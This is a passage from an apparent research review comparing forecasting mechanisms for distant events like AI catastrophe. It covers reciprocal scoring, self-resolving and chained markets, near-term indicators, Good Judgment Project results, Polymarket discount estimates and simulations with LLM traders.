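The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also asked people to predict each other's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who were best at this put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the best predictors plausibly understood opposing arguments best. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, so if most participants gave low estimates, those who shared that view would predict the others well without understanding anyone's arguments.

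There is little evidence for similar methods. Lehmann reviews more than 25 ways of rewarding reports that nobody can check, and concludes that it is too early to recommend their use in science, policy or business, largely because participants struggle to understand them. Lehmann also cites an encouraging 2025 experiment on unlikely events, which tested a close relative of reciprocal scoring. This method compares each person's forecast with the combined forecast of the others, and it improved accuracy about as much as Brier scoring did.

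### Self-resolving markets

In reciprocal scoring, the two groups work separately. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, instead have people forecast one after another, each seeing all the earlier forecasts. The last person has seen the most, so the market uses their forecast in place of the outcome. It works as follows:

1. Each person replaces the current forecast with their own, as under a market scoring rule.
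2. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last.
3. The last few people receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else receives a payment for moving the forecast closer to the final one, or pays for moving it further away.

If the final forecast is 12%, a YES contract pays 12 cents and a NO contract pays 88 cents. With a logarithmic rule and *b* = $1,000, someone who had lowered the forecast from 20% to 10% would gain $20. If the final forecast were 30%, they would lose $125.

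People near the end receive a flat fee because they could otherwise profit by misleading the next person. In Srinivasan and colleagues' example, the forecast stands at 50%, and one person has private evidence that implies 49%, though different evidence would have implied 99%. The next person has almost no additional information and will believe whatever the first person reports. If the next person's forecast determined the payment, the first person would do much better by reporting 99%, because a confident prediction that comes true scores higher than an uncertain one. The lie has less effect once enough later forecasters add their own evidence.

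Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under these conditions:

- Everyone is rational and cares only about expected profit, and everyone knows this.
- Everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the evidence relates to the outcome.
- Different evidence always leads to a different forecast, so others can work out what each person saw.
- Once the outcome is given, one person's evidence says nothing about another's.
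- Nobody's evidence is worthless or nearly conclusive.

The model also assumes that each person forecasts only once. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) calls this assumption worrying and notes that such a market is difficult to run when anyone may join. Someone with several accounts could forecast early with one, then use another to push the price towards that forecast.

Guaranteeing that honesty is the best strategy can require many forecasters. If everyone has run a test that is right 80% of the time, Srinivasan and colleagues' formula gives that guarantee once six later people have forecast. If some of the tests are right only 60% of the time, it requires about 180. Fewer might be enough, but in that case a question that attracts 17 forecasters has far too few for the guarantee. Forecasters are also unlikely to have independent evidence when they all read the same benchmark results.

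Srinivasan and colleagues describe three other equilibria:

- Everyone repeats the current forecast. This earns them nothing, so honesty pays better if gathering evidence is free. If it takes a week of work to move the forecast from 10% to 12%, which under an LMSR with *b* = $1,000 earns an expected $2.10, doing nothing is more attractive.
- People alternate between 0% and 100%. If the market compares each forecast with one a fixed even number of places later, they can all earn unlimited rewards. Using the final forecast for everyone prevents this.
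- Everyone swaps the meanings of YES and NO. This is possible in theory, but it would be very hard to coordinate.

The design never uses the actual outcome. The final forecast can combine everyone's evidence, but if the whole group starts out too sceptical about AI, the market rewards people for sharing that scepticism. Srinivasan and colleagues call empirical tests the most important next step.

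*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) describes a play-money market that picks the winner at random, using the final price as the probability, so a final price of 12% gives YES a 12% chance of winning. The paper argues that participants would openly share what they know and trade as if the truth decided the result, but it acknowledges that some of the supporting reasoning isn't fully formal. The random draw also makes rewards depend partly on luck and adds no information about the event.

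*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes resolving questions using evidence that participants submit. This offers some protection against a confident but unsupported consensus, though someone still has to judge the evidence. The paper acknowledges that the usual guarantees of honesty don't fully apply when the same people can trade and check each other's evidence.

### Chains of short markets

A chain of markets splits the wait into shorter periods but still ends with the real outcome. The essay *Iterative Prediction Markets* suggests annual markets that each resolve to the price of the next year's market, except the last, which resolves on the event.

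Each market in a chain must pay the next market's price, so a contract pays 17 cents if that price is 17 cents. If each market instead paid according to whether the next year's price was above 50%, every unlikely event would trade near zero. As one reader of the essay objected, a question about whether a die will show a six would fall to zero, although the true probability is 17%.

Even then, the chain doesn't remove the effect of discounting. In the running example, nobody would pay more than 86.5 cents for NO at the start of 2031, so the YES price could stay at 13.5 cents. A year earlier, traders who expected that price would tolerate 16.8 cents. Working back to the end of 2026, YES could cost 26.0 cents, the same upper limit as for an ordinary five-year contract. The price could then drift down every year without any news:

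| Start of | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest YES price that attracts no NO buyers | 26.0¢ | 23.1¢ | 20.0¢ | 16.8¢ | 13.5¢ |

Paying interest would correct this for savers, but it would do the same for an ordinary contract. The chain works like a long contract with a compulsory sale every year, and its advantage over an ordinary contract is that traders can leave once a year without finding a buyer.

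The sale is only as reliable as the next market's price. Someone who holds 1,000 YES contracts gains $100 if that price is 20 cents instead of 10. If the next market is an LMSR with *b* = $1,000, raising its price from 10 to 20 cents costs them about $37, even if the price returns to 10 cents in the following market. Averaging the price over a month would make this manipulation harder.

Every market except the last rewards traders for predicting other traders' opinions. The last one gives them a reason to care about the event, because anyone who expects a wrong price to be corrected within a year can profit by betting against it. This incentive is strong when the outcome is two years away. But a question about 2050 would need 24 annual markets, and someone who knows the price is wrong may have to wait through many of them before others agree.

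### Near-term indicators

Organisers can also ask about a different event whose outcome will be known soon. Suppose forecasters put the chance of a distant AI catastrophe at 10%. They also see a 30% chance that an AI system will pass a particular test of unsupervised work by 2028. If one does, they would raise their catastrophe forecast to 24%, and otherwise lower it to 4%. These figures are consistent because 0.3 × 24% + 0.7 × 4% = 10%.

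The organiser can score the 30% in 2028 with an ordinary proper scoring rule, so forecasters have to predict an event rather than each other's forecasts. But the 24% and 4% remain unscored opinions. A forecaster could predict every AI benchmark result perfectly and still be wrong about what those results imply about the risk of catastrophe.

A single indicator also improves a forecast only a little. If the estimates above are right, learning the test result would reduce the expected Brier score on the distant question from 0.090 to 0.082, or about 9%. Organisers can use the same calculation to compare possible indicators. A test that almost every system will pass, or one whose result would hardly change anyone's forecast, would reduce the expected score much less.

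Some useful indicators are expensive to check. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule remains proper if the organiser applies it only with some fixed probability. A sponsor could therefore ask for forecasts on 50 tests of AI systems, then pay to run only five chosen at random, and forecasters would still have a reason to be honest about all 50.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament have resolved. Forecasters' accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so we can't yet use accuracy on early indicators to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust.

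Other questions in the tournament resolve in 2030. Some, such as those about labour force participation in rich countries, depend on official statistics. Another asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The question has a clear deadline, but forecasters still have to predict one person's opinion.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend using reciprocal scoring alongside ordinary accuracy scores. For the invented catastrophe question, an organiser could score the 30% forecast against the test result in 2028 and use reciprocal scoring immediately for the 24% and 4% forecasts. Forecasters would then have a reason to work on all three, though the scoring still wouldn't penalise them for a shared misunderstanding of what the test implies.

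## Experiments that compared mechanisms directly

In theory, a betting pool suffers from late betting, an order book from a lack of counterparties and a poll from a badly chosen formula. To find out how much these problems matter, several research teams have given comparable groups the same questions under different rules. Nearly all of the questions resolved within minutes or months, so the experiments are better evidence on thin trading and pooling than on long waits.

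### Betting pools in the laboratory

In 1995 Plott, Wit and Yang tested whether a parimutuel pool could combine private clues. Axelrod, Kulick and colleagues describe that experiment and their own attempt to improve on it in *Design Improved Parimutuel-type Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (2007). In both experiments, a computer picked one of six outcomes at random and gave each participant three clues. Each clue had a one-third chance of naming the true outcome and a 13% chance of naming each wrong one. Someone with two matching clues out of three could be 49% sure of the answer, while the combined clues of ten or more people nearly always identified it.

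Plott, Wit and Yang found that the final odds contained much of this information, but some people bluffed, and unlikely outcomes attracted too much money. People also waited to bet, even though the pool closed at a random moment.

Axelrod and colleagues ran seven sessions with groups of 9 to 19 students. Waiting to bet cost more, because the ticket price rose from 90 units of laboratory money at the start of each two-minute round to 210 at the end. They also ran some rounds twice, with the same clues and a new pot, and announced the outcome only after the second run. Students could therefore start the second run knowing the final odds from the first.

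In single rounds and first runs, the outcome with the most tickets won 61 times out of 90. The three least popular outcomes drew about 10% of the tickets but won only three times, the same bias towards long shots that Plott, Wit and Yang had seen. In the second runs, the favourite won 30 times out of 42, and the three least popular outcomes drew 6% of the tickets and never won. Axelrod and colleagues conclude that repetition removed the bias. But outcomes with a combined 6% chance would go 42 rounds without a win about 7% of the time, so the sample is too small to show whether any bias remained.

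It is also hard to attribute the whole improvement over the 1995 pool to the rising price, because Axelrod and colleagues used different students and a fixed closing time. Their odds ranked the outcomes only slightly better, and the clearer change was that the odds became more decisive.

A sponsor could also use a rising price in a five-year pool. In the running example, the price would have to rise by more than the 22% that makes up for lost interest, because early bettors also give up the advantage of waiting for news. The experiment doesn't show how much more, because the students had all their clues before betting began and could learn only from each other's bets.

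### Four mechanisms in groups of three

*Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments* (Healy, Ledyard and colleagues, 2008) compared an order book, a parimutuel pool, a market scoring rule and a poll. The participants were Caltech undergraduates in groups of three. Each group used two of the mechanisms for eight rounds each, with half of the groups using them in reverse order.

In the simple setting, the computer secretly chose one of two coins, one that landed heads 20% of the time and one that did so 40% of the time. Each student saw two to four flips, and the group had to forecast the next one. The complex setting had three coins in an unknown order and eight possible results, and the flips of two coins were related. The market had a separate contract for each result.

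Students in the poll stated their probabilities five times and saw the group's average after each round. Some polls score each person separately, but in this one everyone received the same payment, based on the logarithmic score of the final average.

Healy and colleagues measured error as the distance between the mechanism's forecast and the forecast of someone who had seen every clue. The last column counts what they call mirages, in which the forecast moved away from the starting odds in the wrong direction:

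| Mechanism | Error, two outcomes | Error, eight outcomes | Mirages, eight outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order book | 0.262 | 0.696 | 13 of 32 rounds |
| Parimutuel pool | 0.295 | 0.605 | 7 of 23 rounds with bets |
| Market scoring rule | 0.419 | 0.527 | 7 of 32 rounds |
| Poll | 0.266 | 0.418 | 3 of 32 rounds |

With two outcomes, the order book and the poll did about equally well and the market scoring rule did worst, though the differences could be due to chance. With eight outcomes, the order book had the largest error and the poll the smallest. The poll's error was significantly smaller than those of the order book and the pool, but not significantly smaller than that of the market scoring rule. The published version, *Prediction Markets* (2010), keeps the main conclusion that the poll beat the order book when information was complex.

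Healy and colleagues offer several explanations for the poll's success:

- Students in the poll shared one payment, so misleading the others would have cost them money. Three people in the poll first moved away from the right answer and later towards it, compared with 14 in the order book.
- Eight contracts spread the traders' attention too thinly. The order book averaged five trades a minute with two outcomes and only 2.6 with eight, and nearly half of those were in the two busiest contracts.
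- Averaging limited the damage that one confused person could do. With eight outcomes, the last individual report was worse than average in 21 rounds, but the poll's combined forecast was worse than average in only eight. Under the market scoring rule, the last person to trade sets the forecast.

The organisers also subsidised the poll and the market scoring rule, at an average cost of 26 to 35 cents per person per round, but not the other two mechanisms. That may explain part of the difference. Nobody bet in nine of the pool's 32 complex rounds. Axelrod and colleagues, by contrast, had added a bonus to every pot, which gave even poorly informed students a reason to take part.

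None of the mechanisms did well in absolute terms. With eight outcomes, ignoring the clues and stating the starting odds would have beaten the order book in every round and the poll in more than two-thirds of them. The sample was also small, since the 32 rounds for each mechanism in each setting came from only four groups.

A single yes/no question about an AI threshold resembles the simple setting, where an order book performed adequately. Asking for a probability for each of 61 months, or for every combination of a treaty and a chip shortage, is closer to the complex setting. If only a few specialists are available for that task, these results favour a poll, or a market scoring rule if a poll isn't possible.

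### The Good Judgment Project: order books and polls

The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned people to an order-book market or to prediction polls, in which they worked alone or in teams, with hundreds of people in each group. It ranked traders by their earnings and poll forecasters by their Brier scores. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues analysed the project's forecasts of 261 geopolitical events, made by more than 2,400 people over two seasons.

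In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market when the formula included a recency filter, track-record weights and extremizing. Their lead was greatest at the beginning of long questions. Atanasov and colleagues recall in their 2024 paper that the two were about equally accurate in the last few weeks.

The formula and the discussion within teams gave the winning polls two advantages over the market. Teams had up to 15 people each, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. A later study removed the advantage of team discussion by polling the traders themselves.

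### Asking traders what they believe

Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, studied 535 people who traded in the project's order book during its third season. Before placing an order, each trader had to state the probability of the event. The study covers 113 yes/no questions, which stayed open for 102 days on average. These are the results on the 0 to 2 version of the Brier scale, where always answering 50% scores 0.5:

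| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Average of the newest 20% of beliefs | 0.249 |
| The same, weighted by track record | 0.217 |
| The same, extremized | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of the market price and the extremized beliefs | 0.210 |

The gap between 0.227 and 0.210 is small enough to be due to chance. It equals the difference between assigning the correct answer a probability of 66.3% and 67.6% every time. However, combining prices with beliefs was significantly better than using prices alone, so the traders knew things that prices did not reflect.

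Nearly all the formula's benefit came from dropping old beliefs and weighting people by their track records. A sponsor with no resolved questions can't calculate those weights. Without them, the poll in this study would have scored 0.249, worse than the market.

The study's poll was also not independent of the market. The traders saw the current prices before stating their beliefs, so their answers already contained some of the market's information. They were not directly rewarded for stating accurate beliefs, although their answers were broadly consistent with their orders. Their stated beliefs implied an expected loss on only 16% of orders.

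Stated beliefs did best relative to prices when an event was far away. In the first half of each question's life, beliefs scored 0.232 and prices scored 0.271 (lower is better). In the second half, prices were slightly ahead, at 0.185 against 0.191. Dana and colleagues estimate that the comparison shifted in favour of beliefs by 0.014 points for each extra month to resolution and by about 0.020 for each ten-cent increase in the spread. When the spread was close to zero, prices were therefore ahead in the last three months and behind before that.

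The spread may matter partly because the project used the last trade as its forecast. The last trade can be a poor guide when the order book is thin, as the four-order example showed, and a midpoint might have done better then.

Dana and colleagues found little sign that discounting was the main cause of the early gap. Prices were slightly worse calibrated than beliefs early on, but most of the difference was in discrimination, meaning how well the forecasts separated events that happened from those that did not. Unmatched orders didn't explain the gap either, because including the beliefs of people who had failed to find a counterparty made the poll no more accurate.

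Sponsors can act on this with little effort by asking traders for a probability when they place an order. In a simulation, using beliefs only during the first 30 days of each question and prices alone afterward gave a score of 0.218, which achieved about half of the full improvement.

### Order book or LMSR

Atanasov and colleagues also directly tested Hanson's claim that an automated trader helps when traders are scarce. In the third season, the project randomly assigned 664 people to an order book and 679 to an LMSR, with the same 147 questions for both groups. The LMSR was more accurate, scoring 0.211 to the order book's 0.245 (lower is better), a statistically significant difference of 14%. This is equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of 67.5% instead of 65.0%.

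The median number of traders per question was 74 on the LMSR and 80 on the order book, so the LMSR's lead didn't come from having more traders. Its lead tended to be larger on questions with fewer traders, as Hanson had predicted, but the correlation was weak. People also chose which questions to trade, so unpopular questions may have differed in other ways.

The LMSR's estimated lead fell from 0.043 at the beginning of a question's life to 0.009 at the end, but it hardly changed when the researchers measured time in days rather than as a share of the question's length. The LMSR therefore seems to help most soon after a question opens, but its lead wouldn't necessarily keep growing on questions that last for years.

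This experiment also addresses a limitation of the first, in which team polls beat an order book, the kind of market that turned out to be weaker. The project's fourth season compared team polls with the LMSR.

### Elite and ordinary crowds

The fourth season had 136 resolved questions and four groups. Two consisted of superforecasters, with 122 trading on an LMSR and 139 in ten polling teams. The other two had more than 400 ordinary forecasters each. Atanasov and colleagues scored them as follows:

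| System | Ordinary crowd | Elite crowd |
|---|---|---|
| LMSR price | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll, simple average | 0.228 | 0.166 |
| Team poll, full formula | 0.203 | 0.156 |

Choosing better forecasters mattered more than choosing a mechanism. Elite crowds scored about 0.045 (21%) lower than ordinary ones, despite being less than a third of the size. Polls with the full formula scored only 0.015 lower than the LMSR, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A simple average of the superforecasters' answers also beat the best formula applied to the ordinary crowd.

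The polls' small lead depends on the scoring method. The scores above give partial credit for close answers on questions with ordered options, such as ranges of a number. Under the plain Brier score, which does not, the ordinary crowd did slightly better in the market (0.24) than in the poll (0.25).

The two halves of the comparison differ in how people reached their groups:

- Ordinary forecasters were almost all in a system to which the project had randomly assigned them, either that season or the one before. About 7% had switched.
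- Returning superforecasters chose for themselves, and 85 out of 107 chose the polls. New ones mostly stayed with the kind of system in which they had qualified.
- Elite status was a reward for past accuracy, so nobody could assign it at random.

Self-selection may have helped the elite polls a little, since most of those forecasters were already used to working in teams. Atanasov and colleagues calculate that the relative scores would have had to shift by about 25% to give the elite market a significant lead.

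The superforecasters' lead over the ordinary crowd is harder to dismiss. The project selected them on earlier seasons, so good luck on the fourth season's questions can't explain it. But the project also had them work alongside other superforecasters and offered them expenses-paid workshops. They were unusually diligent too, and on average answered more than 70% of the questions and forecast more than five times on each. The 21% therefore reflects the combined effect of skill, effort and better working conditions. A sponsor who recruits people with excellent records but gets only one forecast a year from each shouldn't expect the same benefit.

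Very small elite crowds still did well. When the researchers used only two of the ten teams, or about 24 to 28 people, the simple average scored 0.176, compared with 0.166 for all ten. This is encouraging for AI questions with few qualified forecasters, but those people had qualified through their record on dozens of resolved questions. Skilled forecasters are easier to find in a poll than in a market. The correlation between ordinary forecasters' rankings in consecutive seasons was 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets, where one large bet can determine a trader's earnings. Among the very top forecasters, however, those who qualified through the market later forecast as well as those who qualified through polls.

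The elite market also showed how much the sponsor's choice of *b* can matter. The project fixed *b* at 250 contracts, each worth up to $100 in play money, and gave each trader $10,000 to start. A trader who spent all of it on one question could move the price from 50% to only about 66%. Extremizing the elite market's prices afterwards, with the same setting as for the elite polls, improved their score from 0.173 to 0.161. If *b* was too large, we would expect this improvement from the market-maker bias that Dudík and colleagues describe. By contrast, Dana and colleagues found that extremizing the order book's prices did not help.

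### Short questions and play money

The median question in the Good Judgment data lasted 82 days, and the middle half lasted between 40 and 153 days. The running example would stay open for five years, about 22 times the median. The Good Judgment questions also had to be easy to resolve. Atanasov and colleagues list long-term trends and rare events among the subjects that still need testing.

Polls gain on order books as the horizon grows, but this trend must flatten at some point, and we can't tell where from data on questions lasting a few months. At Dana and colleagues' estimate of 0.014 points a month, the market's score on a five-year question would be worse than the poll's by 0.80, yet a constant forecast of 50% would score only 0.5.

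The stakes were play money and prestige. Participants received gift cards worth about $250 for making at least 25 forecasts, regardless of accuracy. They competed for places on a leaderboard and the chance to become superforecasters. Since play money earns no interest elsewhere, the experiments tested the effects of thin trading much better than the effects of discounting. With real money, traders might research their bets more carefully, but they would also have more reason to avoid a contract that pays out in 2031.

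### Experiments with AI forecasters

Researchers can run far more markets with AI traders than with people, but they have mainly used AI traders to study how a single mechanism works. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) put groups of three AI agents in 1,772 LMSR markets. Each agent had private clues, and all the clues together determined the answer. The contracts were separable in Ostrovsky's sense, so fully rational traders should have pushed the price to the truth in every equilibrium.

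In the two settings with the easiest reasoning, the median market gave the correct answer a probability of almost 100%. In a harder setting it gave 73%, and in the hardest 50%, which is no better than chance. The hardest setting required agents to work out what others had concluded from the inferences of still others, and people in similar experiments also rarely get beyond two such steps. Giving the agents nine rounds of trading instead of three made no significant difference, nor did letting them post messages.

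In April 2026 Galanis ran another 576 markets with the most capable models then available. The models did better in the three easier settings but not in the hardest, where they more often left the price near 50% instead of pushing it strongly toward the wrong answer. That failure is less harmful to someone reading the forecast, but it still means that a well-designed contract and a generous automated trader can't replace traders who understand what a price movement implies. Human markets have a similar weakness. Galanis cites a 2021 analysis by Page and Siemroth of 664 experimental markets, in which prices reflected nearly all the public information but less than half of what traders knew privately.

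Maresca also used AI traders, ten of them in an order book, to study interest payments over a simulated long wait.

*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) compared ways of combining AI forecasts. In its design, each model states a probability and a wager, and the wagers become the weights in the combined forecast. After the outcome is known, a model that wagered *w* receives *w* × (*s* − *o* − *cw*), where *s* is its own score, *o* is a benchmark based on the other models' scores, and *c* is a constant. If a model predicts that it will beat the benchmark by *A* points, its best wager is *A*/(2*c*), so doubling the predicted advantage doubles the model's weight. A model that predicts it will do worse than the others should wager nothing. In an older design, the best wager was always either zero or the maximum, so wagers revealed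 much less about how useful each model predicted it would be.

On four question-answering benchmarks and one forecasting benchmark, this method was about as accurate as formulas that a central organiser trained using the models' internal data. It could suit a sponsor who wants to pool forecasts from competing AI companies that won't share their models' internal data. But the models learned how much to wager from the payouts on earlier questions, so the method needs resolved questions, as the Good Judgment Project's weights did. Models trained on questions that resolve quickly could learn to wager well on next month's events and still wager badly on a question about 2050.

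## Exchange records and simulation: what long waits do to prices

The Good Judgment Project's traders used play money and waited a few months for questions to resolve. Exchange records cover people who tied up real money, sometimes for more than a year. Nobody knows the true probability of a real event, so researchers have to compare prices with how often the events happened.

### How far distant prices stray

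Page and Clemen, in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, made this comparison for Intrade, an exchange with an order book. Their data cover 512,612 trades in 1,787 markets that opened between August 2002 and February 2007. The markets lasted 205 days on average, and the longest lasted 649 days, a little over a third of the running example's five years.

If one candidate wins an election, all the others lose, so five markets on the same election aren't five independent tests. Page and Clemen therefore grouped the markets into 597 competitions and drew ten trades at random from each. For every price from 1 to 99 cents, they estimated how often contracts near that price had paid out. They repeated this 400 times with different random selections of competitions to see how much the results depended on a few events.

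| Price of a contract | How often it paid out, all markets | How often it paid out, political markets |
|---|---|---|
| 20¢ | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| 80¢ | 87.4% | 92.8% |

Both low and high prices were too close to 50 cents, as Antweiler's model predicts. The bias was much stronger in political markets than in other markets, where it was slight. Page and Clemen knew of no established reason for the difference, but suggested that political markets might attract more manipulators. The amount of trading had no significant effect on the bias.

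The bias was stronger in trades made more than 100 days before expiry. Page and Clemen also fitted a curve in which the bias grows with each remaining day. On that curve, a price of 20 cents corresponds to a probability of about 18% just before expiry, 16% with 100 days left and 7% with a year left. The 7% figure is very rough, because they give the daily effect only as 0.001, and rounding alone could put the probability anywhere between 2% and 13%. At five years the curve fails, because it implies that cheap contracts are more likely to pay out than expensive ones, so we can't use it to estimate the bias in the running example.

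Page and Clemen attribute the pattern to discounting. Another possible explanation is that people know less about distant events and misuse what they do know, for example by starting from equal chances for every outcome and adjusting too little. Page and Clemen mention this habit among the possible causes of bias, and their data can't rule it out. Ignorance alone need not cause the bias, because traders with no idea which contracts would pay could price them all at the average success rate, and those prices would be well calibrated.

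Page and Clemen report two observations that bank interest alone doesn't explain. First, people traded at prices above 95 cents and below 5 cents with a year or more to go, although a saver who could earn 5% should refuse to buy the expensive side. Some of these traders may have been gambling for fun or trying to influence the price. Second, the bias persisted even though Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000. Page and Clemen suggest that good traders expect far more than bank interest, since someone who makes 2% per trade earns over 10% in five trades.

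They also tested whether anyone could have profited from the bias by buying every contract priced above 50 cents and selling every contract priced below it. In the later half of the markets, this earned 9.55% on average, but the profit disappears for someone who discounts the future at 25% a year. The bias was therefore large enough to reward a patient saver, but it could persist if most active traders had better uses for their money.

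### What near-certain contracts reveal

*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) tries to separate the cost of waiting from doubts about the outcome by studying bets that almost nobody doubts. For months in 2025, a NO contract on Polymarket's question about whether Jesus Christ would return that year cost about 96 cents. Few traders can have thought his return had a 4% chance. Someone who bought $1,000 of NO would have earned about 4.2% for tying up the money for most of a year, much as they would in a savings account.

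Gebele and Matthes write the price as the probability multiplied by a discount factor, which is today's value of a dollar due at settlement. If the probability is close to 1, the price is approximately the discount factor, and it implies an annual rate of return:

annual rate = (1/price)^(365/days to settlement) − 1

A price of 98 cents with 180 days to go, for example, implies 4.2% a year.

They started with every Polymarket market listed up to the end of 2025 and kept those that stayed open for at least two weeks and had one side priced at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row. They dropped markets in which the price later reversed sharply. They then used the highest prices, where traders presumably had the least doubt, to estimate the discount for each length of wait.

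The main test uses 154,298 daily prices of at least 90 cents from 4,273 markets. These contracts paid out more often than their prices implied, and the gap widened by 1.68 percentage points for every extra 100 days to settlement. Gebele and Matthes measured the gap again after dividing each price by an estimated discount factor, using three estimates that differ in how strictly they select the highest prices. The last column below applies each rate to the running example and gives the highest YES price at which nobody who believes the probability is 10% would want to buy NO.

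| Estimate of the discount | Average annual rate | Widening per 100 days | Share of the slope removed | Highest YES price in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | – | 1.68 points | – | – |
| Very highest prices | 3.06% | 0.88 points | 48% | 22.6¢ |
| Top 0.1% | 4.36% | 0.67 points | 60% | 27.3¢ |
| Top 0.5% | 6.89% | 0.21 points | 88% | 35.5¢ |

With the third estimate, the remaining slope is small enough to be due to chance. The results also held when Gebele and Matthes estimated the discount on one set of events and applied it to another, which removed 56% to 93% of the slope.

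However, dropping the reversals may have created part of the slope. Suppose 100 contracts are fairly priced at 95 cents and five fail. If the researchers exclude those five because their prices reversed, the other 95 all pay out, and 95 cents looks five cents too low. If distant contracts reverse more often, this gap would grow with the wait even if nobody discounted anything. Testing the discount on other events doesn't solve this, because the same exclusion applies to all of them. Gebele and Matthes acknowledge that any remaining doubt about the outcomes would make their rates too high. They checked some contracts by hand, including ones on whether the Earth is flat and whether American inflation would reach 10.1% in 2025, and judged that there was little real doubt about those.

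The discount also varies with who is trading. Before the American election of November 2024, the rates implied by Polymarket prices were loosely correlated with those at Aave, a cryptocurrency lending service (0.30 for 90-day contracts). The correlation weakened around the election, which Gebele and Matthes attribute to an influx of people less familiar with cryptocurrency. A sponsor correcting a price for discounting therefore can't assume that one rate will apply for five years.

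After an outcome is known but before Polymarket pays out, some holders sell winning contracts for 99.9 cents rather than wait even a few hours for the full dollar. The most successful buyer in Gebele and Matthes's data made $23,616 from 34,994 such trades, with a median profit of four cents per trade.

### What the correction leaves unexplained

The 48–88% refers only to how fast the gap grows among contracts that cost at least 90 cents. The effect on overall accuracy was much smaller. In the next table, the typical gap is the square root of the average squared difference between price and payout frequency:

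| Days to settlement | Brier score, raw | Brier score, adjusted | Typical gap, raw | Typical gap, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 5.6 points | 5.5 points |
| 30–60 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 6.4 points | 6.2 points |
| 60–120 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 5.7 points | 5.4 points |
| 120–180 | 0.086 | 0.085 | 7.7 points | 7.2 points |
| Over 180 | 0.107 | 0.106 | 7.0 points | 6.3 points |

The raw Brier score more than triples between the shortest and longest waits, and correcting for the discount hardly changes it. Accuracy probably declines mostly because events six months ahead are harder to foresee, and paying interest would not change that.

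The formula, which sets price equal to probability times a discount factor, is also unsuitable for questions on which people are uncertain. Polymarket traders can combine a YES and a NO contract into a dollar before settlement, so the two prices have to add up to about a dollar, and the formula can't hold for both. For a 50% event five years away, it gives 41.1 cents for each side, although 50 cents would be a reasonable price. Someone who sees an AI contract at 40 cents therefore can't recover the probability by dividing by a discount factor.

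The data also contain few long waits. Only about 8% of the daily prices in the table were more than 180 days from settlement.

### Conversion in markets with several outcomes

On some Polymarket questions with several possible answers, traders can recover part of their money early. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will occur. Someone who holds NO on A and NO on B is certain to receive a dollar, because A and B can't both occur, and will receive a second dollar if C occurs. The two contracts are therefore worth the same as a dollar in cash plus a YES contract on C, and Polymarket lets the holder exchange them for that immediately. In general, a trader can convert *m* NO contracts on different outcomes into *m* − 1 dollars and a YES contract on each remaining outcome.

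Letting traders convert NO contracts into cash shrinks the discount on near-certain contracts. With interest at 4%, a NO contract that is certain to pay a dollar in a year should cost about 3.8 cents less than a dollar. If a trader can convert seven of them into six dollars and one YES contract, the trader has to wait only for the seventh dollar, and the average discount falls to about half a cent. Consistent with this, Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts on Polymarket stayed closer to a dollar in markets with conversion than in markets without it, and closer still when there were six to eight outcomes rather than three to five.

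Suppose the sponsor of the running example asks which of five companies will be first to meet the threshold by the end of 2031. Everyone gives each company a 2% chance and sees a 90% chance that none succeeds. Without conversion, nobody would pay more than 80.5 cents for NO on any company, so each YES contract could stay at 19.5 cents, and the five together would imply a 97% chance that one of them succeeds. With conversion, someone who buys all five NO contracts gets four dollars back and keeps a YES contract on "none of them", worth 74.0 cents today. They would pay up to $4.74 for the set, which limits the five YES prices to a total of 26 cents.

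A single yes/no contract has the same upper limit. Conversion lets a sponsor split a question into many outcomes without multiplying the distortion, but traders still have to wait five years for the basic bet to pay out.

### A simulated two-year wait

Exchange records can't show how the same market would have behaved with a shorter wait. Maresca therefore simulated 400 markets, 100 for each combination of wait (short or long) and interest (with or without). In each, ten copies of the language model GPT-5.2 traded through an order book for ten rounds. Every trader began with $10,000 and saw the results of 200 random draws based on the event's true probability. That probability was always 5% or 95%, but the traders weren't told this.

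The event resolved after either four days or two years. In the two-year version, a trader could put any remaining cash into savings, which returned 8% over the period, or into shares with an expected return of 20%. Half the markets also paid interest at the savings rate on the final market value of each trader's contracts.

| | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 4 days, interest | 2 years, interest |
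|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.0 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth held in contracts | 75% | 17% | 74% | 62% |
| Final gap between bid and ask | 1.3¢ | 2.7¢ | 1.1¢ | 2.3¢ |

Without interest, the longer wait increased the average error by 0.72 percentage points. Interest removed 0.60 points of that increase, or about 83%, but this percentage is imprecise because the data are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.1 points. The result also depends on how one measures the price. Using the midpoint between bid and ask instead of the last trade, the longer wait adds only 0.40 points, which could be due to chance.

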